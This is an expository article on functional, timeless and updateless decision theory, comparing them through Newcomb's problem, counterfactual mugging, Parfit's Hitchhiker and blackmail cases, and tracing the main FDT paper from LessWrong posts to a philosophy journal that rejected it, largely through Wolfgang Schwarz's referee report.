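# Functional and Timeless Decision Theory in Academic Philosophy Journals: The Publication Record

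## The decision theories and how philosophy journals select papers

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that rivals the two theories philosophers have argued over since the 1970s, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). CDT is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. EDT is the view that one should choose the act that gives the highest expected value when taken as evidence. FDT is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision algorithm wherever anyone computes or predicts that algorithm. The fullest statement of FDT is Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 preprint *Functional Decision Theory*, which a philosophy journal rejected. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a shorter defence by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, appeared in The Journal of Philosophy in 2020.

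Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. MIRI took up decision theory because its researchers wanted a rule of choice that was precise enough to build into a machine and would still work when other agents could predict the machine's behavior by inspecting or copying its program.

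### Newcomb's problem, worked three ways

Newcomb's problem separates the theories most cleanly. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor has since left, and nobody will change the contents.

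In his review of the 2018 essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer concedes that the set-up is fantastical, but he adds that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, the easiest of these to see, two people who know that they reason alike must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate, and each can infer a good deal about the other's choice from her own.

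On all three theories, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value. To calculate an action's expected value, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The theories differ in which probability she should use.

An evidential decision theorist evaluates each act using the probability that box B is full given that she performs it. If she learned that she was going to take one box, she would be 99% confident that the predictor had foreseen it, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learned that she was going to take both, she would give only a 1% chance to finding the million, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the value of one-boxing under EDT, which must be a slip, since they give $990,000 for the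 same sum under FDT.) With these prizes, she would take one box if the predictor's accuracy were anything above 50.05%. However, an agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so she cannot work out how likely box B is to be full given that she takes one box.

A causal decision theorist starts from the fact that box B is already full or already empty. She has some credence *p* that it is full, and her choice does not change *p*. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × *p* plus $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × *p* plus $1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too and leaves box B empty, so she typically gets $1,000.

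Defenders of CDT know this and do not regard it as a refutation. Their standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher James Joyce, is that the predictor's game rewards irrational people. They say a rational player can regret having to play it, but once the boxes are in front of her, she would be foolish to leave $1,000 behind.

A functional decision theorist grants that her hand cannot change what is in box B, but she takes herself to be deciding what her decision procedure returns, not how her hand moves. A predictor who is right 99% of the time must have an accurate model of that procedure, so whatever the procedure returns today, the model almost certainly returned yesterday. If the procedure returns "one box", she takes one box and box B is 99% likely to be full, which gives an expected $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", box B is 99% likely to be empty, which gives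 an expected $11,000. These figures are the same as EDT's, and she also takes one box.

A natural objection is that by the end of this reasoning she is almost sure the million is there, so she might as well take the extra $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this misdescribes the alternative. To consider taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure returning "two boxes", and in that scenario the predictor has predicted it.

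Although FDT and EDT give the same numbers here, they differ in the smoking lesion problem, which imagines that smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Under the simple form of EDT, an agent who would enjoy a cigarette should refrain, because smoking it would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, she should smoke, because the lesion doesn't involve a model of her decision and she would have it or lack it whatever her decision procedure returned.

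### The three formulas

*Cheating Death in Damascus* sets the theories out in a common notation that makes the difference easy to locate. Let *a* be an act, *s* a state of the world (such as "box B is full"), *P* the agent's credences, and *u*(*o*[*a*, *s*]) the value to her of the outcome that *a* produces in *s*. In each case the agent adds up over all the states:

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(o[a, s])

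CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(o[a, s])

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(o[a, s])

The values on the right are the same in all three formulas. In the EDT formula, the agent conditions on her act as she would on any other news, so every correlation between the act and the world goes into the result. The other two contain an operator, *do*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It requires a graph, *G*, with arrows from each variable to those it influences. To evaluate *do*(Act = a), the agent sets the variable Act to *a*, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

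In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. Because no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, setting Act to "one box" doesn't change the probability that box B is full, which is why *p* dropped out of the comparison above. The top node in the FDT graph is FDT(P, G), the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her credences and her graph. The article's slogan, "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," refers to setting this node, which changes both the act and the prediction because it has arrows to each.

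All three formulas give the same answer when an agent's act correlates only with things it causes, as is the case in most of ordinary life. They can differ only when the act correlates with something it doesn't cause, usually because of accurate prediction.

The compact formulas leave out what the agent observes before choosing. A follower of EDT or CDT updates her credences on the observation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of FDT, the observation is instead one of the function's inputs, and the agent considers what the function should return on that input. If box B is transparent too and the agent sees the million in it, she should take both boxes according to EDT and CDT. On FDT she should still leave the $1,000, because an agent whose procedure returns "two boxes" on seeing a full box will rarely see one.

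### Subjunctive dependence and counterpossibles

The arrow from the decision procedure to the prediction represents what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*, not causation in the usual sense. Two things are subjunctively dependent when they would vary together because both depend on the same computation, whether or not one causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be confident that the other also shows 7336, though no signal has passed between them. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are not linked in this way, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model.

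FDT favours taking one box only if the prediction depends on how the agent decides. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, since her decision could not have changed the prediction.

Subjunctive dependence raises a logical difficulty because it requires FDT to use *counterpossibles*, conditionals whose "if" part is impossible, such as "if 6288 + 1048 came to 7337, both calculators would show an odd number". Suppose that the function FDT, run on the agent's inputs, returns "one box". This is a mathematical fact, so the function returns "one box" on those inputs in every possible world. Yet to evaluate two-boxing, the agent must work out what would follow if the function returned "two boxes" on the same inputs.

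Most philosophers begin from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of conditionals, on which "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and every conditional that starts from A is true by default. "If the function returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" is then true, but so is "if the function returned 'two boxes', box B would be full", and the agent has no basis for choosing. Philosophers have proposed other accounts of counterpossibles (conditionals that start from something impossible), but none is yet a worked-out theory of the kind FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

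They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, and they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably from open conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. The comparison is imperfect because the mathematician does not know which is impossible, whereas an FDT agent who follows her reasoning to its end is nearly certain what her function returns. Their formula avoids the problem by taking the graph *G* as given, with the logical arrows already in place. They say that perhaps the largest open problem in the theory is how an agent might discover those arrows from observation and experiment. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds another open problem, how to measure the similarity between algorithms, since a real predictor would run only an approximation of the person whose choice it predicts.

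### How philosophers divide on the problem

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, polled academic philosophers on Newcomb's problem in 2009 and again, in its latest survey, in late 2020. Of the 1,071 who gave an answer in 2020, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2% one box, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and most of the rest chose neither. A further 714, or 40% of all respondents, skipped the question or said they did not know the issue well enough, more than for any other main question in the survey. In departments comparable across the two surveys, opinion changed little.

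The PhilPapers survey asked which option people would take, not whether they accept FDT, and a one-boxer may hold EDT, FDT, or no general theory. The survey does show that two-boxing has no majority among philosophers at large, so a theory is not eccentric just because it implies that one should take one box. But decision theorists in the survey favoured two-boxing more strongly than other philosophers did, and an editor will look for a decision theorist to assess a paper on FDT.

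### How a philosophy journal selects papers

Authors who submit to a philosophy journal normally remove whatever would identify them from the manuscript, including thanks to colleagues and references to their own earlier work. The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, for example, names the earlier theories that FDT generalises but has the words "citations redacted" in place of the references. Anonymity is meant to let the referees, the specialists who advise the editors, judge the argument without regard to the author's reputation or employer. In principle this helps writers from outside the universities, but it protects them much less once a signed preprint is online, since a referee can find the author by searching for the title or a distinctive term.

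An editor reads the submission first and may reject it immediately, which philosophers call a desk rejection. Otherwise, the editor sends it to referees, often two, who are usually unpaid and may take months. Each referee reports on the paper's merits and faults and recommends accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. If the faults seem serious but fixable, the editors may reply with a "revise and resubmit", which means they will consider a revised version. That version commonly goes back to the same referees. It has a better chance than a new submission, but the journal may still reject it.

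Referees advise a journal's editors, who decide whether to publish a paper. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the main FDT paper. He writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he recommended accepting a resubmission with major revisions, but that the paper had already been through one round of revision and the editors rejected it. He found their decision understandable.

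Schwarz estimates, as a referee and without a count from any journal's records, that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions. If he is roughly right, these journals reject many papers that other journals go on to publish, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad. An acceptance is stronger evidence that a paper is good, but with so few places to fill, luck in the choice of referees must also matter somewhat.

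Much of the literature on FDT has reached readers by routes other than a journal, and these carry different guarantees. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online themselves. The moderators of a server such as arXiv check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarly work, but they do not referee its argument, and the authors can replace the text later, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in 2018. A workshop paper has usually passed a quick review by the organisers or a small committee, whose main concern is whether it deserves discussion at the meeting. Standards vary a great deal from one workshop to the next. (The large conferences in computer science are a separate case, because they referee papers in full and researchers there treat the proceedings much as philosophers treat journals.)

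When a journal publishes a paper, it means that an editor, advised by specialists, thought the paper fit to enter the discussion. Schwarz expects a paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He does not have to agree with it, so although he thought FDT mistaken, he did not count that as a reason to keep the paper out. He remarked that he is "rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers".

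## From forum posts to a journal submission, 2009 to 2018

Yudkowsky introduced the ideas behind FDT on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning that he had helped to start earlier in 2009. According to the forum's index page, LessWrong's *timeless decision theory*, on 20 July 2009 he posted a list of problems that his timeless decision theory (TDT) could not solve, before he had set out the theory itself. In August, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he offered his own theory, which became updateless decision theory (UDT).

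### Timeless decision theory

Dai asked why Yudkowsky had not said earlier that TDT mainly concerned uncertainty about logical facts. Yudkowsky (2009) replied on 19 August with a quick summary in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He wrote that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she carries out. He thought a proper explanation would take "a mini-book".

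Yudkowsky (2010) set out the theory in a report, *Timeless Decision Theory*. He starts from the causal graphs that causal decision theorists use and adds nodes for computations whose results the agent does not yet know, including the agent's own decision. An agent who follows the theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem, by the same reasoning as an FDT agent, and two agents who run the same computation cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In Solomon's Problem, a relative of the smoking lesion in which the act is only a symptom of a hidden condition, the agent ignores the correlation between them, as a causal decision theorist would. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, published the report itself, without journal peer review.

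Yudkowsky also claims in the report that an agent who follows CDT or EDT would, given the option, choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems. He had illustrated the case of CDT in the discussion under Dai's post. Suppose that a CDT agent can rewrite her own program at 7 a.m. and expects to meet predictors later. If a predictor reads the program after 7, her rewrite causes the prediction, so by CDT's own standard she should become a one-boxer in such cases. But the rewrite cannot causally affect a predictor who read the program at 6:59, so she still takes both boxes when she meets that predictor. Yudkowsky thought this dividing line went against common sense, but he conceded that it is consistent with CDT.

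### Updateless decision theory and counterfactual mugging

Dai describes the agent as a program, S, with access to its own source code. S receives an input, X, which stands for everything the agent remembers and perceives, and must return an output. To compare two outputs, S works out the logical consequences of returning each one on X. Any program that calls S as a subroutine would run differently, and so would any program containing a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical world as a program of this kind, with S embedded in it.

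He acknowledged two large gaps. He gave S a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply beliefs about mathematical facts that S cannot settle, and assumed that the subroutine worked. He also assumed that somebody could translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

Up to this point UDT and TDT are close, and Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on reaching what he called the key insight independently. They differ over what the agent does with an observation, as in counterfactual mugging, a case devised by another forum member, Vladimir Nesov. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. The agent knows all of this when the coin lands heads and the predictor asks for the money.

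A TDT agent conditions on what she has seen, so once she knows that the coin landed heads, she assigns tails zero probability. Her computation does influence the prediction that would have mattered on tails, but this adds nothing to the value of paying because she has ruled tails out. She compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an agent who calculates after seeing the coin gets a different answer from the one she would have wanted herself to give beforehand, and he did not know how to handle this within TDT.

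In Dai's theory, the agent keeps the probability of each result at one half instead of updating in this way, and chooses the output for the input "heads" that gives the best average over both results. Dai has her start with $100. With a perfect predictor, an agent who pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an average of $5,050. An agent who refuses ends with $100 either way. The UDT agent therefore pays, and would do so with any predictor more than 50.5% accurate.

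The argument for paying is that anyone who heard the rules before the toss would want to be someone who pays. The objection is that the agent decides after the toss, when she knows how the coin fell and that nobody will ever receive the $10,000, so she would be giving up real money for a possibility that did not come about. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains a similar problem, joined the discussion and remarked that paying is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every outcome of a quantum event occurs, because the $10,000 then exists on another branch. He and Nesov would also pay if the coin were ordinary.

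Dai used an urn example to show that an agent who never updates can still learn. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the agent must give a probability that the next ball is red. The policy with the best average score is to use the history of draws to work out what fraction of the remaining balls are red, and give that as the answer. An agent who updated her beliefs would give the same answers. The agent who never updates responds to evidence here because the best policy does, but in counterfactual mugging the best policy does not.

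Yudkowsky said that Dai might have solved one of the open problems from July, but he found the consequences startling. He imagined a coin toss that puts one person in a red room if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one copy of her is created in a red room and an astronomically large number of copies in green rooms. On one common way of reasoning, someone who wakes in a red room should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails, since almost everyone created on heads sees green. Under Dai's rule, she acts as if tails had a 50% probability. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". In February 2010 Dai corrected a fault in the original version by having the agent optimise her whole strategy at once, with a strategy being a complete list of what to do on each possible input.

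### The choice not to write for journals

The two men explained in the same discussion why none of this had reached an academic journal. Yudkowsky had been saving the central insight for "a PhD thesis or some other publication", because he expected anyone who had it to work out the rest quickly. He had also been using Newcomb-like problems to test would-be AI researchers, and publishing the answer would have spoiled the test.

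Dai noted that universities already employed decision theorists and wondered whether to try to interest them in the problems. But he said he had no "skill/experience/patience/willpower" for academic papers. He had once submitted a cryptography paper to a conference, which rejected it with comments he considered nonsensical, and he had not tried again. He granted that he could have persisted, but suspected that he would then have had a different career and would not have been working on decision theory.

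Much of the early theory was in comment threads that even participants found hard to follow. One reader complained that others kept invoking TDT as if it were real when Yudkowsky had not published it. Dai told Nesov, whose ideas he admired, that a reader "almost has to have the same idea already" to understand him. A referee checking the theory's origins would have had to reconstruct them from exchanges like these.

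### Papers for computer scientists

MIRI's researchers took the work to computer scientists before philosophers. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, was written for AGI-2015, a refereed conference on artificial general intelligence. They argue that an agent who is part of the world she reasons about needs counterpossibles. They try to formalize these in two ways, one using graphs, as the later FDT formula does, and the other using a search for proofs.

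In a proof-based theory, the agent and her surroundings are both programs. She looks for proofs of statements such as "if I do this, I receive $10" and performs the act with the best proven result. But a true conditional can mislead her. Suppose she is choosing between $5 and $10 and first finds a proof that if she takes the $10, she gets nothing. She takes the $5. Because she never takes the $10, the conditional has a false "if" part and ordinary logic counts it as true, so her proof contained no error even though it led her to the smaller sum.

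Proof search works better in a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code, a setting that game theorists call program equilibrium. MIRI researchers and their collaborators studied a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It never cooperates with a program that always defects, but two copies of it cooperate with each other, even though this seems circular. Löb's theorem explains why. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the sentence "both programs cooperate". If S were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so S would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove S, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. The group presented this result in 2014 at a workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial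 intelligence, where papers get a lighter review than at the main conference.

Soares and Fallenstein also wrote an extended version of their AGI-2015 paper. MIRI issued this version as a technical report in 2014, and they posted it as a preprint in 2015. Their reason for studying decision theory was an engineering one. They argued that a machine more capable than people may face situations its programmers never imagined, so the programmers need to understand why its algorithm should choose well there.

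This is a good reason to want a precise theory, but it does not answer the philosophers who defend two-boxing. A causal decision theorist can agree that an engineer should build a machine that takes one box, because such machines end up richer, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. To persuade her, the authors would have needed to argue about what rationality is.

### A new name and an absent co-author

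Yudkowsky and Soares made that argument in the main FDT paper. According to MIRI's *New paper* post, they drafted it before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and it was much longer until philosophers commented on it. They removed a discussion of proof-based decision theory, and other material they cut became the Damascus paper, which was presented at a philosophy workshop in 2017, before the main paper was published. MIRI (2017) announced the main paper on 22 October.

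By then the theory was called functional decision theory (FDT). MIRI's *New paper* post on the Damascus paper explains that "UDT" had come to cover Dai's original proposal, his corrected version and several proof-based theories that nobody recommended as a guide to action. The researchers wanted a broader label that carried fewer philosophical commitments and was easier to explain to outsiders. They chose "functional" because the theory treats an agent as carrying out a mathematical function from her goals and observations to an act. They described FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and said that TDT, Yudkowsky's original theory, was wrong to condition on observations. FDT therefore matches Dai's theory on the question that separates it from TDT.

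Dai nevertheless declined to be a co-author. His disagreement was over how an agent should imagine her algorithm returning something else. Yudkowsky and Soares have her *intervene* on a node in a graph. Dai would have her *condition* on the statement "my source code returns this output", much as an evidential decision theorist conditions on an act. She can do this only while she is unsure what her code returns, so his version needs probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet settled. In symbols, with V for the value of the outcome, the two versions maximise different expectations:

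Intervening: E(V | do(algorithm returns a))

Conditioning: E(V | algorithm returns a)

Dai found conditioning simpler and more elegant, and he knew of no compelling argument for the graphs, though he was glad for others to explore them. He had originally specified UDT in terms of conditioning, so he said people who saw his name on a paper about graphs would wonder what had changed his mind. Soares said he had tried to keep the formalism general enough to allow for Dai's approach. The paper mentions that approach in a footnote as a possible "evidential version of FDT" and notes that no one has a formal definition of probability conditional on a false logical sentence. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai still described FDT as MIRI's variant of UDT and listed the choice between conditioning and graphs among the unsolved problems.

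### Parfit's Hitchhiker

FDT does no better than EDT in Newcomb's problem and no better than CDT in the smoking lesion, so Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on Parfit's Hitchhiker, a dilemma from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which they think FDT beats both. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and pay it to the driver. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

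Suppose the agent has reached the city. If she follows CDT, she keeps her money because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. If she follows EDT, she also keeps it, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only tell her that she will lose money. But an agent who can foresee this reasoning cannot honestly promise to pay. When she says "I'll pay" in the desert, the driver almost certainly recognises the lie, and she dies.

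An FDT agent asks what her decision function should return on the input "I am in the city". The paper does not calculate the expected losses for this case, but they can be calculated from its numbers if the driver is right 99% of the time about both honest and dishonest promises. If the function returns "pay", the agent has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying because the driver misjudges her, an expected loss of $10,990. If it returns "keep the money", she has a 99% chance of dying and a 1% chance of a free ride, an expected loss of $990,000. She therefore pays, and because she can foresee that she will, she can truthfully promise to pay.

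Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see the million before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these judgements conflict because the problems have the same structure. The driver and the predictor each confer a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if they expect the agent to give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference in intuition to framing: people picture the cash in one story and the death in the other, and cheating a rescuer also seems ungrateful. In the transparent problem, an FDT agent expects $990,010 from a function that returns "one box" on seeing a full box, and $11,000 from one that returns "two boxes".

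Yudkowsky and Soares offer three arguments for accepting this result, the first of which concerns precommitment. They note that followers of both CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they could, and infer that it is rational to act as though one had done so. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept the premise but reject the inference, holding that an agent can rationally bind herself in advance against an act that will be rational later.

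Yudkowsky and Soares also object that an EDT agent, unlike an FDT agent, would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem, since she takes only one box if she cannot see what is in it. They find it alarming that a rational agent should expect to be worse off for learning the truth.

The argument they rely on most is that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. They say the other two arguments get their force from this one, and they ask whether a parent who accepted CDT would have to hide the decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter. Schwarz says the whole paper is driven by the intuition that we should judge whether a pattern of behavior is rational by how good it is for the agent. Someone who judges each act by the agent's actual situation, with the million already visible, will not accept this measure, so the higher average will not show her that the act is rational.

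### The claim about fair dilemmas

No decision theory can do best in every dilemma, since anyone can invent a mind-reader who pays $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in "fair" dilemmas, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the dilemma at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds to people's choices, not to the theory behind them. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair case in which FDT does worse than a rival.

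Their main illustration beyond Parfit's Hitchhiker is the mechanical blackmail problem, from Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 preprint. A blackmailer has information whose release would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She starts it and writes to the victim only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay after receiving the letter, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, so they get blackmailed. An FDT agent would refuse to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never write to her.

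With an imperfect predictor the policy has a price. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects the agent to pay. Refusing then costs an average of $900, which is less than the $1,000 that a payer always loses, so the FDT agent refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the prediction was wrong and that she is about to lose $1,000,000. If the chance of error is above 0.1%, she pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, presumably a slip for 0.11%, since an error rate of 0.011% would cost a refuser only $110 on average.)

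The authors admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and one of their footnotes shows why it would be hard to write one. It describes a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on behavior, yet that agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. The authors consider the game unfair to the FDT agent and suggest comparing her result with the CDT agent's result in a game built around a copy of him. But they know of no general method for turning one such game into the other.

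A problem Dai raised in 2009 is a stronger challenge to the claim. He imagined a population in which most agents follow TDT and cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas because they expect to meet others like themselves. A few agents who look no different always defect, and they do better than everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that a TDT agent cooperates only when this makes the other player sufficiently more likely to cooperate, so the TDT agents would defect too if there were enough defectors. This limits their losses but does not help them while defectors are rare. Dai's later post, which makes the defectors CDT agents, lists the problem as still open. The problem looks fair by the informal standard, since nobody in it rewards or punishes agents simply for following a particular theory. A defender of FDT could answer that the two kinds of agent face different problems, since an FDT agent's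 choice is linked to those of most people she meets and a CDT agent's is not. That answer would require the definition of fairness that the paper leaves for later.

### Dominance, Joyce's theorem and the missing graph

Causal decision theorists argue for two-boxing from *dominance*, since taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever is in box B. This argument does not depend on whether one-boxers or two-boxers end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the comparison changes the agent's act while holding the prediction fixed, which they liken to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. One-boxing does better if the agent instead holds fixed the link between her decision and the prediction. They conclude that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between them. Their reply removes an argument for CDT but,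 for the same reason, does not provide one for FDT.

They also claim for FDT a mathematical foundation that Joyce built for its rivals. A representation theorem is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximising a given kind of expected utility. Joyce's theorem, from 1999, covers theories of this form:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of outcome *o*, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that *o* would occur if the agent did *a* after observing *x*. The theorem doesn't specify how to read the hooked arrow, so evidential and causal decision theorists can each use their own reading. Yudkowsky and Soares propose reading a ↪ o as "*o* would follow if the decision function returned *a*", and they say that FDT then meets Joyce's conditions, as CDT does.

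They give no separate proof, but the claim is plausible once the agent has her graph, because intervening on a node leaves her with an ordinary set of probabilities. The claim answers the suspicion that FDT is not an expected utility theory at all. It gives no reason to prefer FDT, since Joyce's theorem supports all three theories equally.

The weak point is still the graph, which the formula takes as given because Yudkowsky and Soares say it is not clear how to define the operator they would have liked. That operator would take any mathematical sentence and return the probabilities an agent should have if that sentence were true. The agent could then ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false.

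They also consider whether the agent could avoid counterpossibles by asking instead, "What if I used some other decision function?" This is possible, since she might well have used another. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function she really uses. To get the right answer, she must imagine the predictor responding as if *that* function had behaved like the other one, which is the impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

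Yudkowsky and Soares revised the preprint in May 2018, keeping the abstract and all ten section headings that MIRI had listed in October 2017. A philosophy journal rejected their submission.

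## The rejection of the main paper and the referee's objections

Almost everything publicly known about the rejection comes from a 2018 blog post by Schwarz, who refereed the paper. He does not normally publish his referee reports, but made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory was having trouble gaining ground among philosophers. He does not name the journal. Any other referees' reports are not public, and neither are Yudkowsky and Soares's responses to the journal, so outsiders cannot check whether the editors had further reasons or what changed in the revision the two had already made.

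The manuscript he refereed also differed slightly from the preprint. He quotes it as calling a dilemma fair when the outcome depends only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior", where the preprint has only "behavior". This may be why some of his complaints fit the preprint better than others.

Schwarz illustrates his disbelief in FDT mainly with three cases: Blackmail, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and Procreation.

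### Blackmail

Suppose someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The victim is certain she will never be in this position again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because if her decision procedure returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably never have approached her. Schwarz cannot see how this is relevant, since the blackmailer *has* approached her: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

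He concedes that this is not much of an objection. He finds refusing insane, Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational, and neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

The example also requires a more accurate predictor than it seems to. A commenter on Schwarz's blog pointed out in 2022 that an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that people who would pay always receive the threat. Refusing then costs, on average, $1,000,000 times the chance that the blackmailer wrongly threatens a refuser. This is less than $1 only if she makes that mistake less than once in a million times. If she makes it once in a hundred, the FDT agent pays the dollar. Schwarz replied, correctly, that an FDT agent would still refuse to pay some highly reliable blackmailer, which is enough for his argument.

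LessWrong users discussed the post in January 2019 in a thread titled *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. One argued that the blackmail case was logically inconsistent, because a blackmailer who predicts correctly never threatens someone who would refuse, and that a theory is not at fault for doing badly in situations that cannot happen. Another replied that people make mistakes, so even a known refuser can receive a threat. Schwarz confirmed on his blog that he had fallible predictors in mind. The inconsistency objection doesn't help the main paper much anyway, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent should sometimes refuse even when she has the letter and knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly.

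A user called dxu gave a more interesting defence in the same thread. In dxu's example, a superintelligent being will pay you $500 if it predicts that you would beat Kasparov at chess. The payment depends on a game that never takes place, and one could tell the story from the point of view of the imaginary player, who would not know he was imaginary. dxu argued that the person reading the blackmailer's letter may likewise be either the real victim or the victim as the blackmailer imagines her. If she pays, she is almost certainly real, but if she refuses, she is probably imaginary and her refusal protects the real victim.

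Another participant raised a dilemma for this defence. If the blackmailer's prediction creates a conscious copy of the victim, the reader of the letter might be the copy, and her refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the real victim alone. CDT could then recommend refusing too, depending on the probabilities. If the prediction creates no copy, because the blackmailer has merely noticed that the victim looks nervous, the victim would have to doubt whether she exists at all. When a reader showed Schwarz dxu's argument in 2020, he said he was sure that he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

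### Transparent boxes and two ways of keeping score

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Schwarz again looks at the choice the agent actually faces. If she can see the million, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares look at how followers of each theory do on average. Suppose 100 FDT agents and 100 CDT agents face a predictor who is right 99% of the time. About 99 of the FDT agents find the million, and each leaves with $1,000,000. About one of the CDT agents finds it and leaves with $1,001,000. The FDT agents are far richer as a group, but among the agents who find the million, the CDT agent does best.

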